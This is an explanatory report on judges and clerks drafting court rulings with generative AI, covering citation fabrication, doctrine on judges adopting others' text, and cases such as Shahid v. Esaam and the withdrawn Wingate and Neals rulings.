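# Court rulings drafted with generative AI: the risk of unchecked text and the case for human verification

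## How rulings are written and where generative models enter

A court ruling is a written decision in which a judge settles a legal dispute, or one step of it, and explains why. Since about 2023, judges and their staff in several countries have drafted parts of rulings with generative models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Judges issued some of these rulings with invented parties, quotations or precedents, or with a stray comment from the chatbot left in. Lawyers and engineers usually call an invented case, quotation, party or fact a hallucination, but fabrication is the plainer word.

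These episodes raise three questions. How does unchecked text affect a court's legitimacy, meaning its standing to be obeyed? Why do trained lawyers trust fluent text more than they should? How much checking is it reasonable to ask of judges and clerks, many of whom used the software because they were short of time?

### What a ruling contains

Most rulings have four parts, though their headings and sequence vary by country. The facts cover who the parties are, what happened between them and what the court has already done in the case. The law consists of the statutes and earlier decisions that apply. The reasons connect the law to the facts, explaining why the judge believed one witness over another or why a precedent fits. The order states the outcome, often in a single sentence, such as that a claim is dismissed, a company must pay or a prisoner must be released.

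Many legal systems require judges to give written reasons for their decisions. Brazil's constitution voids decisions that lack reasons, Italy's requires reasons for every judicial decision, and the European Court of Human Rights treats them as part of a fair trial. The duty is less consistent in US federal courts, where a judge who tries a civil case without a jury must set out findings of fact and conclusions of law but may decide many motions in a line or two.

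In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the English Court of Appeal gave the usual justification for requiring judges to explain their decisions. A trial judge had preferred one side's expert in a dispute over a property valuation without saying why, and the appeal judges ordered a new trial. They held that parties need to know why they won or lost, partly so that the loser can tell whether an appeal is worth bringing. They added that having to write reasons concentrates the judge's mind, which makes the decision more likely to rest on the evidence. AI drafting weakens this second justification, because a model can produce the reasons without anyone having thought the case through.

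Appeal courts depend on the reasons too. They seldom hear the witnesses again, so they work from the record and the ruling. They examine questions of law afresh but mostly leave findings of fact alone unless those are plainly wrong. This deference is justified only if the trial judge actually weighed the evidence. If the reasons are defective, the appeal court can vacate or annul the ruling, leaving it with no legal effect, even if the outcome might have been right. In common-law countries, later courts also treat the reasons of higher courts as law, so a fabricated passage can affect other people's cases.

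Legitimacy has two senses, and a court can have it in one sense but not the other. A court has normative legitimacy if its authority is justified, for instance because it follows fair procedures and gives sound reasons. It has sociological legitimacy if people accept its authority. An invented precedent that nobody notices harms a court's normative legitimacy without affecting public acceptance. If the public distrusts a careful AI-assisted ruling, the court loses sociological legitimacy even though its authority is still justified.

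### From the clerk's desk to the docket

In many courts, someone other than the judge writes the first draft of a ruling. In a US federal trial court, a motion goes to chambers, meaning the judge and the judge's staff. A law clerk, often a recent graduate on a term of a year or two, reads both sides' briefs and the record, researches the law, and writes either a memo or a full draft. The judge may give instructions before this work or only after it, then edits the text and sends it back. In careful chambers, a second clerk opens every cited source and compares it with the draft. The judge then signs the ruling, usually electronically, and staff file it on the docket, the public register of the case. Commercial databases copy it from there.

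On an appeal panel, one judge's chambers prepare the draft and circulate it to the other judges, who join it, ask for changes or write separately. English trial judges mostly write their own judgments. Judges also sign text written outside chambers. In many US state courts, the winning lawyer submits a proposed order, and the judge can adopt it unchanged.

So a judge's signature has always meant that the judge answers for the words, whoever wrote them. This is the best precedent that defenders of AI drafting have, but it is good only up to a point, because a judge can ask a clerk where a citation came from, and the clerk has a career at stake. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one US federal judge as saying that citing hallucinated cases in chambers was "a terminable offense". That threat doesn't work on software. AI-generated text can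 enter the drafting process at any step, through a clerk, the judge or a party's lawyer, and is then subject to whatever checks the chambers already had.

### How a model produces a citation

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, well. Further training on human feedback makes its output more helpful and better organised. Given an instruction and any attached documents, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, thousands of times for a long court order. It does not look up information during this process unless someone has attached a search tool.

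Legal prose is well suited to text generation because so much of it follows set forms. A US case citation consists of a name, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example that a model produced: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The citation has every element, and a case does begin on page 348 of that volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

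A system can get the format right and the substance wrong because the format occurs in training text an enormous number of times, while the link between an obscure case and its particular numbers may occur only a handful of times, or never. For a landmark decision, the most likely continuation is usually also the true one. For an obscure case, the system still has to produce some number, and it produces one in the right format. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes this as putting linguistic fluency ahead of factual accuracy.

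A law clerk in one of the chambers that Jaitley and colleagues surveyed had finished a memo for her judge and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's version were fake. The judge did not know which tool she had used, so we can't tell from this example how often current products fail.

Nonexistent cases are also the easiest errors to catch. Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds:

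- a citation that matches no case at all
- the name of one case attached to the reference of another
- the right case with the wrong page
- a quotation that does not appear in the case
- a real case that does not support the point

A clerk can find the first two kinds of error by typing the reference into a database, but has to read the source to find the last, a real case or record document that does not say what the text claims. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, for example, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a genuine 2007 decision, for a requirement that plaintiffs identify the precise defamatory words, but the decision contains no such requirement. Lawyers misstated cases long before chatbots existed. Fabrications, however, were rare until language models arrived, according to Liu and colleagues, who have since identified more than 1,000 filings that contain them.

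Research products from Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial legal databases, use retrieval to make fake cases much less likely. The software first searches the database for passages relevant to the user's question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The model can then copy real citations from those passages, and a separate program can also check that each cited case exists. But the search may miss the decision that controls the question, or return one that a higher court has since overruled, and the model still generates its description of what a case held token by token. Jaitley and colleagues similarly find that legal tools can mitigate the risk of fake cases, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a holding are harder to eliminate.

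Checking a draft against a case-law database will also miss some errors, because the database contains nothing about the dispute itself. Only a comparison with the case file will expose an invented party or testimony that no witness gave. Verification therefore has to mean checking each claim in a draft against the case file or the legal source before the judge signs.

People skip that step partly because a model's errors are hard to spot. A confused human drafter tends to leave traces, such as a hedge, a gap or a missing page number, whereas a model's wrong paragraphs read just like its correct ones. Fluency, meaning how smooth and professional a text reads, is no guide to its truth. Overtrust is relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and search less for evidence against it. Gultekin-Várkonyi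 argues that fabrication and overtrust make each other worse in legal work, since the fabrications obscure how the output was produced and the persuasive style discourages anyone from asking. Her argument is conceptual and needs to be tested by experiments.

### Four uses

Judges can use AI in chambers in four different ways. A judge may have a model summarise the file by condensing briefs, transcripts and exhibits, or by building a timeline. The judge may also use it to find statutes and precedents, or to draft the reasons, which are the text the court will issue. Finally, the judge may adopt the model's answer about who wins.

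The stakes rise in roughly that order, but the categories overlap. A summary that omits the one letter supporting the tenant tilts the case against the tenant, even though the judge still decides it. The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model only drafts a ruling or also decides it. The judge keeps the decision with "Write an order denying this motion on these grounds" but leaves it to the model with "Write an order on this motion." The two resulting documents may look identical, so telling them apart later requires traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct which tool someone used, with what instructions, and what a person then changed.

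The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges, all early adopters, in October and November 2025. All 13 said that judges must remain "the deciders". They mostly used generative AI for routine work. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, an account of the same interviews, lists ideas for speeches, staff training and meeting notes. Some of the judges had also tried having a model draft opinions, but only after deciding the case independently.

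Deciding a case before drafting the ruling is a sensible practice, but it has a drawback that *Flannery* helps to explain. Judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify their chosen result on paper and find that they can't. A judge who has a model write the justification may never discover this problem, because the model will produce a respectable argument for either side.

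AI drafting may also enter rulings through their routine parts. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) described federal judges exploring AI for jury instructions, questions to ask at hearings and procedural histories. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. A procedural history states who the parties are and what they filed, so a model can introduce factual errors even in text that looks like harmless boilerplate.

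### How many judges use AI

Courts, judges, prosecutors and lawyers already use AI, "sometimes with official sanction", according to a United Nations (2025) report on judicial systems, and sometimes on their own initiative. Individual use is hard to count. The best attempt so far is by Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four types of court. Of the 112 who responded (22.3%), just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used one. The most common tool was AI research on Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

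Of the 110 judges who answered the question about specific tasks, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Only 1.8% (two judges) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% used it to edit them. Another 4.5% used it to inform decisions and 1.8% to make them. If the drafting share held for all 1,738 judges, about thirty would be using AI this way, but two judges are too few for a reliable estimate.

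These figures are probably low for chambers as a whole. Fifteen judges reported using some of the tools, three of them weekly, but a few questions later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Several did not know what their staff did. Judges put research use by others in chambers at 39.8%, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their clerks' use than to overstate it. The low response rate could have biased the figures in either direction, since enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply and embarrassed users less likely. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

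State courts look different. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports on a survey of 116 judges and other court staff. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. Across all respondents, the most common use was drafting and editing documents, mostly on public platforms such as ChatGPT, but these documents were not necessarily rulings. The report gives no response rate, and its publisher belongs to a company that sells legal AI. One judge commented, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues". That judge now uses AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law, without the clerk who might have caught an error. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reported that 17% of 443 respondents to the previous survey in the series worked in courts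 using generative AI. That question was about the court, not the individual, so the two results do not show a trend.

The most quoted worldwide figure is older and less specific to judges. UNESCO's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024) presented a survey of more than 500 people in 96 countries, which found that 44% used AI tools in their work and 9% had received training or guidance from their institution. UNDP, the UN's development agency, was still citing these results in 2026. Because the respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, the survey cannot show what share of judges use AI, let alone draft with it.

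Heavy caseloads encourage judges to use AI. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he accepted a move to a civil court, where cases are numerous and repetitive, only because he was ready to work with AI. He made the tools part of his team's routine and says the team checks everything. In England and Wales, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) notes, judges' informal use is not part of any pilot or design process. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports from data gathered by Brazil's National Council of Justice that use by judges has risen sharply, and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it.

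## Judges who signed other people's text: Cojocaru in Canada and Shahid v. Esaam in Georgia

Long before generative AI, judges issued text they had not written and sometimes had not checked, usually supplied by one side's lawyer. Appeal courts had to develop rules for when this made a ruling invalid, and they can now apply those rules to AI drafts. The fullest discussion is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), a medical negligence case.

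### A judgment copied from the winning side

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth in 2001. His mother, Monica, had an earlier caesarean, and her obstetrician recommended a vaginal birth this time. Her uterus ruptured during labour, which cut the baby's oxygen supply. The staff had 10 to 15 minutes to deliver him safely but took 23, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves held the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million.

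The trial judge's reasons in Cojocaru ran to 368 paragraphs. He copied 321 of them almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so, which meant that the explanation the defendants received for losing was mostly their opponents' argument. He wrote 40 paragraphs himself, and the remaining seven combined his own words with the plaintiffs'.

The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two votes to one. According to Turnham (2011) in *Case Law Update*, the majority concluded that the reasons could not represent Groves's own analysis of the issues. Justice Smith dissented. He also found the copying troubling, but he saw enough of Groves's own work to conclude that Groves had thought the case through.

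The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Smith on this point. Chief Justice McLachlin treated the complaint as one about procedure, meaning whether the judge had reached the decision fairly, whatever its merits. Courts presume that a judge acted with integrity and impartiality, as she swore to do. The losing side has to rebut that presumption with cogent evidence, and the threshold is high. The test is whether a reasonable observer, told everything relevant, would think that she "did not put her mind to the evidence and the issues" and failed to reach an impartial decision of her own.

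Copying alone does not meet that test because nobody expects a judge to be original. Copying matters only as possible evidence that the reasons don't reflect the judge's thinking. The summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013) explains that the worry is not about a judge taking credit for someone else's prose. Crediting the source would not settle the question, since a judge can credit a passage without having thought about it. The Supreme Court found it enough that Groves had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions, changed the amount of damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

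The court then turned to the merits and reversed most of what Groves had decided. Only the obstetrician who had recommended the vaginal birth remained liable, because she had not properly explained its risks. Groves had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, for example, but no operating room with an anaesthetist was free in time to prevent the injury. The presumption of integrity does little to show that a judgment is right. This one was 87% copied and passed the test of process, but it was wrong about four of the five defendants, who waited four years for the correction.

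McLachlin still advised judges to use their own words. In a passage reprinted in BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court*, she wrote that doing so "helps to ensure that the judge has independently considered the issues". She thought it mattered most in complex cases with disputed facts, and much less where the answer is so clear that a judge can adopt one side's draft order. But she described this as best practice, and failing to follow it is not a ground of appeal.

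### The American rule

US federal courts also tolerate copying, at least for findings of fact. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a schoolteacher sued after a North Carolina city passed her over for the job of recreation director and chose a man. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the trial judge first issued a short memorandum announcing that she had won and giving the main findings, then asked her lawyer to expand it. The city filed detailed objections to the lawyer's draft, and the lawyer replied. The judge's final findings differed considerably from the draft.

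The US Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that these were the judge's own conclusions. It also stated a broader rule that even when a judge adopts a party's proposed findings verbatim, "the findings are those of the court", and an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. The rule is reprinted in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying. The justices still disliked the practice and warned that lawyers who already know they have won may exaggerate when they write the findings.

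Some appeal courts refuse to extend this tolerance to the opinion, where the judge explains the reasoning. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a trial judge issued what was essentially the winning side's proposed opinion. The federal appeal court said it could not condone this, because an opinion is "tangible proof to the litigants" that the judge wrestled with their arguments.

LLRX also describes *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), in which the trial judge copied about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its typing errors. The ruling repeatedly referred to numbered "Facts" that were not in it but in a separate document the judge had not adopted. The judge had also changed the brief in 94 places, which persuaded the appeal judges that the trial judge had at least read it, but they still ruled the findings inadequate. A chatbot's stray comment in a ruling is similar evidence of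 copying, and when one appears, it is sensible to check for the judge's edits too, as the *Andre* appeal judges did.

### An order resting on two cases that do not exist

The older cases involved real arguments about real law, but in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), the text the trial judge borrowed cited two cases that do not exist. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, through a published notice instead of having papers delivered to her. A spouse may do this only after a diligent search. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court in October 2023 to reopen the case because, she argued, he had not searched properly. The judge held a hearing and denied her request in the order containing the false citations.

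Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently drafted the order. She had already cited both fake cases in her response to Shahid's petition, along with five others that the appeal judges could not find. Shahid's side told the appeal court about the two fake cases in its application to appeal and again in its brief. Lynch did not address this in her own brief. Seven of its 15 citations were to invented cases, and four were to real but irrelevant ones. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request for her fees.

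Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge got it right. The judges held that she had rebutted this presumption of regularity because the defect was plain from the order itself, and that they could not meaningfully review a ruling that relied on nonexistent cases. They vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. They suspected AI but made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases in the order.

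The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) described *Shahid v. Esaam* as the first time its author, a law blogger, had seen a court note that a judge had cited likely hallucinated cases. In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated an order that cited hallucinated cases and denied a new trial to a woman serving life for murder. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared the order for the judge. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* quotes the justices' instruction that neither side's lawyers may prepare the replacement. A month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia's Court of Appeals found at least one fake case in another order drafted by a lawyer. Berman's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026)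 reports that the judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of the order's errors.

A California court reached the opposite result on similar facts. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (March 2026) was a dispute between former spouses over visits to the family dog. The ex-wife's lawyer cited fake cases, and the ex-husband's lawyer missed them and repeated them in the proposed order that the court signed. When the ex-husband appealed, the judges held that he had forfeited the objection, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that they also warned judges to verify authorities before signing.

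A month before that decision, James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argued for the opposite in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*. Mixon (2026) proposes that fabricated authority should always lead to reversal, even if nobody shows that it affected the result, because an appeal court cannot review a decision that rests on cases that don't exist. The forfeiture rule has merit because it gives lawyers a reason to check early and denies a second chance to a party whose own lawyer put the fakes in front of the judge. But it only settles which spouse should bear the loss. The court has still issued, and now upheld, an order that cites nonexistent law.

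### Applying the Cojocaru test to a model's draft

Under *Cojocaru*, a judge's use of a model to draft reasons would not be enough for a Canadian appeal court to set the judgment aside, and neither would the judge's failure to disclose it. The court would consider the complexity of the case, what and how much the judge copied, and what role the copied text played in the reasons, which are the factors that a commentary on Mondaq lists. A judgment that copied a model's summary of the procedural history in a simple debt claim would almost certainly be upheld, but one that copied a model's account of which witness to believe after a long trial ought to be at risk of being set aside.

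A losing party would find it hard to prove that a judge had copied a chatbot's draft. The defendants in *Cojocaru* could compare the judgment with the plaintiffs' submissions and count the copied paragraphs. A chatbot's draft is stored in someone's account, outside the court file, so the losing party has nothing to compare unless chambers keep the prompts and drafts.

The signs of independent thought that saved Groves's judgment would also be weaker evidence if the borrowed text came from a model, which isn't arguing for either side. When Groves departed from the plaintiffs' text, a reader could infer that he had thought about the case, because the plaintiffs' lawyers were unlikely to argue against their own clients. But a model asked for a balanced judgment may well reject some of the winner's arguments, reduce the damages and rephrase everything. A judge who had read none of the evidence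 could sign that text, and it would look more independent than Groves's did.

A fake case in a ruling is good evidence that nobody looked up the citation. It is weaker evidence that the judge ignored the dispute, since a judge might listen to every witness, decide carefully and then leave the citations to software. One fake case among twenty citations probably would not rebut the presumption, but two out of two might.

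The Georgia judges asked whether the order, as written, gave them anything to review, which spared them from guessing at anyone's state of mind. Argentine judges have since disagreed over much the same choice, between examining how a ruling was produced and examining its reasons. The Georgia question works better for fabricated authority because a court can answer it by reading the order. It does not address accurate reasons that no judge thought through, but those are a problem only if judges owe the parties their own thinking.

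### Is a model like a clerk, or like the winning lawyer?

Defenders of AI drafting can cite Richard Posner, a prominent US appeal judge. He saw no deception in a judge signing a clerk's draft, since readers care about a ruling's value as a decision and not about who wrote it (Saenz, 2014, *El Plagio de los jueces en las Sentencias*). A model also has an advantage over the winning lawyer because it has no client. The *Anderson* justices worried about victorious lawyers overreaching, but that worry mostly disappears if a judge gives the software both sides' papers and an even-handed instruction. A court that accepts the winner's draft would need to explain why it refuses a more neutral one.

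The best explanation is that a lawyer's draft comes with protections that a model's draft lacks. Lawyers owe professional duties to the court and can be penalized for breaching them, as Lynch was when the court fined her. With a model's draft, the judge alone is responsible for making sure the text is sound.

Opposing parties can also challenge a lawyer's draft before the judge signs it. In *Cuyler v. Allstate* (2007), another ruling in the LLRX collection, Georgia's Court of Appeals held that a judge may ask one party for proposed findings as long as the other parties know about it and can respond. Nobody outside chambers sees a model's draft until the judge has signed it, but the same is true of a clerk's draft.

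A court can question a human drafter. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that at the hearing in *Payne*, the chief justice asked Leslie whether the phantom citations were in the order she had prepared, and she told him they were not. The court then demanded an explanation. She acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft the order, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. If a judge asks a chatbot why it cited a case, its answer is newly generated text that isn't based on any memory of reading the case.

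These protections worked poorly in the cases above. Lynch filed invented cases despite her duties, and the ex-husband's lawyer in California passed along his opponent's fake cases. In *Payne*, and probably in *Shahid*, a model produced the false text, which reached the judge under a lawyer's name. The protections did help correct the errors, since an opponent found the fake cases in *Shahid* and the court had a lawyer to hold responsible in both Georgia cases. When a draft is written inside chambers, no opponent reads it until the ruling has taken effect, so the judge has to do the opponent's checking beforehand.

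A judge could adapt the procedure in *Anderson* by writing a short memorandum with the result and the main findings, having a model expand it, and sending the draft to both sides for objections before signing. The parties would have a strong incentive to check the citations, and the memorandum would record what the judge had decided before the software wrote anything. This would add a round of filings and some weeks of delay, which is too much for a routine motion, and it would help little where the losing party has no lawyer.

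## Two withdrawn US federal rulings and the removal of a judge from a case

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings that their staff had prepared with the help of a chatbot. In both cases, the losing side's lawyers reported errors in the ruling on 22 July, and the judge took it off the public docket the next day. Julien Neals of New Jersey announced that he had issued his ruling in error, then wrote another. Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced his with a corrected text under the original date and refused to explain what had happened. In October 2026, an appeals court removed him from the case.

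### The restraining order of 20 July 2025

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, which the legislature passed in April 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. It also forbids them to engage in eight "divisive concepts", such as the idea that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. The state can withhold money from institutions that don't comply. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations sued in June, arguing that the law was too vague and violated free speech. They asked Wingate for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that keeps things as they are until a full hearing, usually for no more than 28 days. He heard both sides on 24 June and issued the order on 20 July.

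Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in the order. Eleven of the plaintiffs it named had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. Nobody had sued two of the named defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education. According to the order, three universities had already cancelled DEI programming because of the law, but the record contained no evidence of this. The order also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and who, the appeal judges later wrote, "may not even exist".

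These inventions are plausible. The phrases about stereotyping and scapegoating are defined terms in an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2020, and Mississippi's list of divisive concepts closely follows the order's list. A model that produces likely text would tend to add the two phrases whether or not Mississippi's legislators had. The extra plaintiffs are also groups that might well have joined such a lawsuit. A reader who knew the subject but not the case file would have had little reason to question any of this.

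### The replacement

Lawyers for the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, listed the errors in a motion on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not oppose it. Wingate granted the motion the next day in a short docket entry that ended "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW", according to a letter Grassley (2025) sent him. The court then removed the original order and posted a corrected version dated 20 July.

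The state asked Wingate to restore the original to the docket, marked as superseded. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and adding, "No further explanation is warranted." On the same day he extended the restraining order by fourteen days.

A clerical error is a slip in copying or recording, such as a wrong date, and US federal rules allow judges to fix one without being asked. Wingate made one in his letter explaining the affair, where he twice gave the case number as 21-cv-417 instead of 25-cv-417. The intended number is obvious, and correcting the digit changes nothing of substance. But eleven extra plaintiffs and four missing witnesses are errors about who brought the case and what evidence they had.

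Wingate held a hearing on 5 and 6 August to decide whether to block the law for longer. The plaintiffs called three witnesses, and the state called none. His 22-page ruling of 18 August, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (2025), granted a preliminary injunction to keep parts of the law blocked until the case ended. He found those parts unconstitutionally vague and likely to chill academic freedom, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked*. The ruling mentions the July episode once, in its history of the case, where Wingate wrote that he had replaced the restraining order with "a revised, corrected version shortly thereafter".

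### The Senate inquiry and Wingate's answer

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who chaired the committee that oversees the federal courts, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. He asked Wingate nine questions, including whether anyone in chambers had used AI, what checks people had done, and why the original order was no longer public.

One of Grassley's questions concerned a double standard. In *Lewis v. Entergy Mississippi*, another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Grassley asked how those errors differed from the ones in the restraining order, which Wingate had called clerical. In his view, the mistakes in the order "do not appear to be simple slips of the pen".

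Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the judiciary's central administration, for it to pass on to the senator. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather publicly available information on the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. The text that reached the docket was an early draft that had skipped the usual review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the legal reasoning or the result.

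Perplexity bases its answers on a web search, but federal court papers are mostly kept in a records system that requires an account and charges by the page. Wingate did not say whether the clerk had uploaded the papers to Perplexity. If the clerk hadn't, the software may have had few sources besides news coverage and what the model had learned about similar lawsuits, which would explain why the plaintiffs it named were plausible but wrong.

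### The Fifth Circuit's decision

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. A panel of three judges vacated the injunction on 22 October 2026 and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case to another judge. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but the state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

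Judge Jerry Smith, in an opinion joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, called the proceedings "a botch job" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The corrected restraining order also contained a fabrication, a citation to a nonexistent Fourth Circuit case called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). The invented name is plausible because the Fourth Circuit has decided real desegregation cases against Norfolk's school board, including *Riddick* in 1986.

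Smith and Engelhardt also had an ordinary legal disagreement with Wingate. They thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent, and Smith's opinion spends ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the law and which precedents to apply. Such a misreading can be enough to vacate an injunction even if the judge wrote the order without AI. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the decision as holding that fabrications in one order are enough to vacate a later one.

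The fabrications matter more to the decision to assign a new judge. Appeal courts routinely correct legal errors and usually send the case back to the judge who made them. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassigning a case. Under the stricter one, the appeal judges consider whether the trial judge would struggle to set aside the rejected views, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the looser one, they consider only whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel described reassignment as an extraordinary power and found both tests met.

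In three sentences, Judge Catharina Haynes agreed with the outcome but joined only the opinion's last paragraph, which vacated the injunction, returned the case to the trial court and ordered reassignment. She added that the next judge should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate. All three judges therefore wanted a new judge, but only two endorsed the criticism of Wingate and the instructions on the law.

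The panel did not sanction the judge, whereas the lawyer in *Shahid* had to pay $2,500. Appeal panels don't fine trial judges. Complaints of judicial misconduct go to a council of judges in the circuit, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office. The practical burden fell on the plaintiffs, who lost their injunction and must now persuade a new judge, although no one has accused their lawyers of putting the false material into the order.

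### The CorMedix opinion

Neals's case was a lawsuit by shareholders who said CorMedix, a drug company, had misled them. CorMedix asked him to dismiss it, and he refused in an opinion of 30 June 2025. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about three kinds of error, which Grassley (2025) summarised in his letter to Neals. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made. It contained quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. It also misstated the outcomes of real cases, reporting that courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits they had dismissed.

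The invented statements were the most serious errors, because a case like this depends on what the company told investors. In one, CorMedix's chief executive, Joseph Todisco, supposedly announced that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". In the other, CorMedix supposedly claimed in October 2019 to have the controls and processes it needed for approval. If the company had made these statements and they were false, making them could have been fraud.

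The errors about the defendants' statements and about other courts' rulings both made the shareholders' case look stronger than it was. One would expect such errors if someone had told a model which way the ruling would go, but the public account does not include the instructions given to the software.

Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July. His new one, issued on 19 August, again refused to dismiss the case.

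Neals (2025) wrote in a letter of 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the decision without telling anyone. This broke the rules of the law school and of the judge's chambers, where Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting but had only told staff verbally. As in Mississippi, he wrote, the docketed text was an early draft that had not gone through review.

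Neals's new opinion did mention the withdrawn one, although Grassley had accused him of saying nothing about it. Neals pointed to a footnote in which he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. But the footnote doesn't mention the false quotations or ChatGPT, so someone who read only the new opinion wouldn't learn what was wrong with the earlier one.

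The two judges' letters, dated a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word. Both describe "several levels of review" and call the ruling a draft "that should have never been docketed". Perhaps one judge borrowed from the other, or both worked from a common text. Either judge's account may still be true, but the matching descriptions are not independent evidence that both chambers normally reviewed their drafts this way.

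### Where the checks failed

Neals's ban was the earliest safeguard, and it failed because it depended on the intern obeying it. Neals had no way to see that someone had used ChatGPT. Wingate's letter doesn't mention any rule on AI in his chambers at the time, so his clerk may not have broken one.

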